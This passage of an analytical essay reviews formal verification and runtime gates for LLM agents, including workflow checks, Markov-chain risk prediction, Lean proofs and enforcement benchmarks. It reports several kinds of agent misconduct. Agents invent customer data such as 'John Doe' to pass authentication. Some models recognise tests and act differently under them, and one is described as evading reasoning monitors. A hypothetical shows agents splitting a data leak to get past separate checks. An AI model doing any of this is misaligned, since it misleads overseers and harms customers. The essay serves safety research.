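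The program first checks the graph's structure. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step to an agent that answers emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The program reports the path that ends at the drafting step. It can also find loops with no exit and, optionally, paths that reach a sensitive tool without human review.

The program then checks rules about the order of steps. It turns each rule into a small automaton that records, for instance, whether a required review is still outstanding. It searches all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The largest search in the tests covered 24 pairs. Structural checks of an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

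Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects and ten had no human review. The team wrote the workflows itself and included defects on purpose, so these figures show that the program can find defects but don't measure how common they are. The search also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed.

The program treats every branch as possible, so it over-approximates the order of steps. Its labels are less reliable. In one framework, for example, it identifies a human review by the word "human" in the node's name. A review called "manager_approval" therefore causes a false alarm, while an automatic step called "write_human_summary" could be counted as a review when there is none.

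The rules can also require less than they seem to. One example, "Every deployment needs approval", is written as a rule that *approve* must eventually follow *deploy*. That is a liveness property, and the program handles only safety properties, so it instead checks that *approve* occurs before *deploy* occurs again. An agent can therefore deploy unapproved software once and stop without violating the rule. Even the intended rule has the agent get approval after it deploys, not before.

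The rules refer to tool names and kinds of step, not to the content of messages, so they would not detect the leak through the ticket comment. Xavier and colleagues state that they do not verify the content of language-model output.

### Predicting danger from recorded runs

Many agents have no fixed graph because the language model decides what to do as it goes along. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) instead builds a model from the agent's behaviour. It records runs, reduces each state to a few facts and counts how often one of these abstract states follows another, which produces a Markov chain.

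One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. In the recorded runs, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases it turned the stove on in the next step, which gives a probability of about 17%. A step that never occurred would get a probability of zero, which would make it impossible in the model. The program can avoid this by adding one to the count of every step that the modeller considers possible.

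While the agent runs, a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If the probability falls below a threshold, the program either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's instructions. Wang and Wei tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the language model.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
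|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings to the language model cut unsafe runs by 65% and kept 80.4% of the original completions, for a completion rate of 47.7%. The review by Dantas and colleagues mistakenly gives 80.4% as the completion rate. Stopping the agent was safer, but at the strictest threshold the agent finished only about one task in ten.

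Wang and Wei also tested the method on a driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the program raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The program gave its longest warning, 38.7 seconds, only with a threshold of 0.7, and at that threshold it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

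The method has a statistical guarantee, but the experiments do not meet its conditions. Estimating the probability to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes at least 185 runs, and sometimes far more. Wang and Wei used 30 runs per scenario or task, and they describe their results as a test of usefulness, not a certification.

More runs would not help if the formal model records the wrong facts. Suppose the robot's errands outside the kitchen take either two minutes or twelve, equally often. The model records only whether the robot has been away for ten minutes, so it treats the first minute and the ninth as the same state. Half of the recorded departures end in a violation, so the model gives a 50% chance of staying safe throughout the errand. But if the robot is still away after three minutes, it must be on a twelve-minute errand, and a violation is certain unless somebody intervenes.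 If the robot is stopped when its estimated chance of staying safe is below a threshold, a threshold of 0.3 never triggers a warning before the violation, while 0.7 stops the robot as soon as it leaves, even on short errands.

### Proofs that assume each step works

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, describe workflows in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They check a workflow in three layers:

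1. The first layer checks the structure, for example that no step reads a variable before another step has written it.
2. The second gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, and checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs.
3. The third examines a completed run to find the step that failed. It uses Lean where it can, ordinary programs for some other conditions, and a language model as judge for the rest.

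In one software-repair workflow, a step has to verify a fix using evidence from the previous step. But the workflow runs each step without the earlier conversation, so the step doesn't have that evidence. The second layer detects this before anyone runs the agent.

The second layer assumes only that the language model *can* produce a result that meets a step's postcondition whenever the precondition holds, not that it always will. The check of the support agent covered every choice the language model could make, whereas this proof covers only the runs in which every step succeeds. It shows that the plan is consistent, but an agent following the plan can still fail.

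The assumption failed in one of the published runs. The agent fixed a superficial symptom of a fault in Django, a web framework, and the verification step accepted the fix even though some tests still failed. The third layer identified that step, and a revised workflow solved the problem.

To test the second layer, the team had a language model write 40 workflows and selected three that passed and three that failed for each of two benchmarks. Five other language models then carried them out. On 50 hard software problems, the models solved 58.3% with the workflows that passed and 43.5% with those that failed. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

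The comparison involves many runs but few workflows. Even if all three passing workflows beat all three failing ones on a benchmark, picking three of the six at random would produce the same split one time in 20. The test also measured how often agents completed their work, not how often they did something unsafe.

A language model also wrote the preconditions and postconditions. The team checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors, about 2.5%. All 36 made a condition too weak, which can hide a fault, but correcting them changed none of the verdicts.

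### Translating rules into logic

People usually write safety rules in ordinary language, and translating a rule into logic can produce a well-formed formula that means something else. For example, a rule might forbid the agent to pay a refund before the customer has authenticated.

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ¬refund U authenticated | No refund before authentication, and every customer must eventually authenticate, even one who only asks about opening hours |
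| G (refund → F authenticated) | The customer authenticates before or after the refund, so the agent may pay first |
| (¬refund U authenticated) ∨ G ¬refund | No refund before authentication |

A model checker accepts all three formulas, and it would correctly prove that the second holds for an agent that pays first and checks identities later.

Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck. They report that language models produce grammatical temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but often with the wrong meaning. Their figures for meaning come from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

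These figures are weak evidence about safety rules today. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current ones are far more capable. *Planetarium* also tests descriptions of starting situations and goals, such as stacking blocks in a certain order, rather than prohibitions. Its strength is that it tests meaning exactly, by turning the translation and the correct answer into graphs and checking whether they match. But it has an efficient version of this test for only three kinds of planning problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses six kinds but can still test meaning for only three, and it compares structure for the others.

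Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the translation figures "very low", the lowest level on their adapted version of GRADE, a scale from medical research. This rating means that further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. Seven of the review's nine main claims have the same rating, mostly because each is based on one or two narrow studies. A later check also found that the review had missed ten earlier studies that met its criteria.

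### Blocking actions during a run

A gate can enforce safety properties because refusing an action never turns a safe run into an unsafe one. But it cannot make the agent finish its work, and even a gate that refuses everything satisfies every safety property. *What Can Be Enforced?* also examines rules that count, such as "at most three refunds per customer". It allows separate counters that only go up, because some questions about rules with unrestricted counters are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

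The gate's rules can contain mistakes, so *Tether* (2026) checks them against seven safety requirements before use. A language model tries to write a proof in Lean or to find a counterexample. Lean checks each proof, so a mistake by the language model cannot make a false theorem pass. The proofs use induction over the agent's actions, so they cover runs of any length.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents complete tasks when a checker can block their actions. They used 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with the rules in its instructions, rather than a formal gate. It reviewed each proposed action, but after three rejections in a row, the program carried out the last proposal anyway.

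The checker blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. The table compares agents without a checker to agents whose checker had the full rules.

| Language model and domain | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
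| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The table shows that safe completion was no lower with the checker in any of the four settings, so it does not support Dantas and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement reduces safe completion. Agents seldom finished a task, and when they did, they had usually broken a rule, with or without a checker. The clear drawback was extra computation, since agents with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

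The most common violation was inventing data. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. In a formal model, *authenticated* would be true, and the rule about refunds would hold even though nobody had established who the customer was.

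With GPT-OSS-20B, an audit found invented data in 93.7% of all runs in the shop. A third of those runs had no checker, so invention must have been common there too. Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents invent data after the checker blocks their first plan. A simpler explanation, which fits the audit, is that the checker probably failed to recognise most of these cases as violations.

Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that has not already appeared in the session. An ordinary program can check this exactly. The gate would have rejected "John Doe", but it would not stop an agent from using another customer's real number if that number had appeared earlier.

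Blocking forbidden tool calls need not make an agent less useful. Agent-C, another system in the review, makes the language model generate a permitted call instead. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Long tasks, recognised tests and teams

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Current agents work for much longer. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a time horizon, defined by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) as how long people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's largely software-based tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

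In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the longest between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If an agent takes one action per minute of human work, a task that takes a person 27 hours involves 1,620 actions. Suppose the chance that an action is unsafe and gets past the checker is one in 10,000. The chance of at least one such failure is 0.3% over 30 actions, but 15% over 1,620. Proofs by induction, like those in *Tether*, avoid this problem for the rules they cover, but estimates and language-model judges do not.

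Methods that learn from recorded runs also assume that the agent behaves the same way after deployment, but language models increasingly show signs of recognising tests. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

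One such sign is that a model's written reasoning mentions how someone will grade it, which OpenAI calls verbalised metagaming. This is not harmful in itself, and a model that recognises a test may behave no differently. But OpenAI warns that such reasoning may stop appearing in readable form during training, so counting written signs can miss cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on an earlier model, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

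An agent that recognises when it is being tested can make estimates of its risk much too low. Suppose an agent leaks data in 5% of ordinary runs but never in runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it leaks data in only 1% of all test runs. A Markov chain built from the test runs then underestimates the leak rate by a factor of five.

A third assumption is that verifiers can check agents one at a time. Suppose the shop divides the work between an agent that can read customer records but not send e-mails and another that can send e-mails but not read the records. Each passes a separate check of the rule against e-mailing customer data. Then the first agent gives the second a summary containing a customer's address, and the second e-mails the address to the courier.

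A joint model can catch this if *has_data* spreads with every message from an agent that has data. But after a few messages, *has_data* is true of every agent in the team, and the gate blocks all e-mail. To avoid this, the verifier again has to judge what each message reveals. Dantas and colleagues also list collusion, cascading failures and misplaced trust between agents as risks that separate checks cannot capture. None of the seven verification and enforcement systems they compare fully addresses safety among several agents.

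### Whether proof can scale to such agents

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue for safety guarantees with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model. They accept weaker versions of each part, such as a verifier that bounds the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

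Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model, not to the physical world. A strong guarantee about the world would need an accurate model of it and detailed data about its current state. Dickson expects neither to be available soon for the most important threats, even with help from advanced AI.

Finding proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. *Tether* uses a language model to find them, on the grounds that such models have recently become promising at writing proofs and finding counterexamples.

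Linking a proof to running software remains harder. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) verifies a small gate that holds an agent's actions until someone approves them. The number of states grows from 729 in a small configuration to 74.8 million in a larger one, but a proof by induction covers configurations of any size. Three of the four kinds of check apply to a model that follows the code line by line. The fourth runs the deployed code, but only for a limited number of orderings of its steps.

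Dalrymple's programme is more promising for agents that act through software than for robots, because much of a software agent's environment consists of programs that somebody could model. A model of the ticket software could include the e-mails it sends after each comment. But the shop would need a model of every connected system, and would have to update it whenever a supplier changed a setting.

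Dickson's objection becomes stronger the further the safety requirement extends beyond the gate. Proving that no e-mail leaves without approval requires an accurate model of the gate and of every route by which e-mail can leave. Proving that no customer's address reaches someone who would misuse it also requires a model of the people who read the ticket, which better proof search does not provide.
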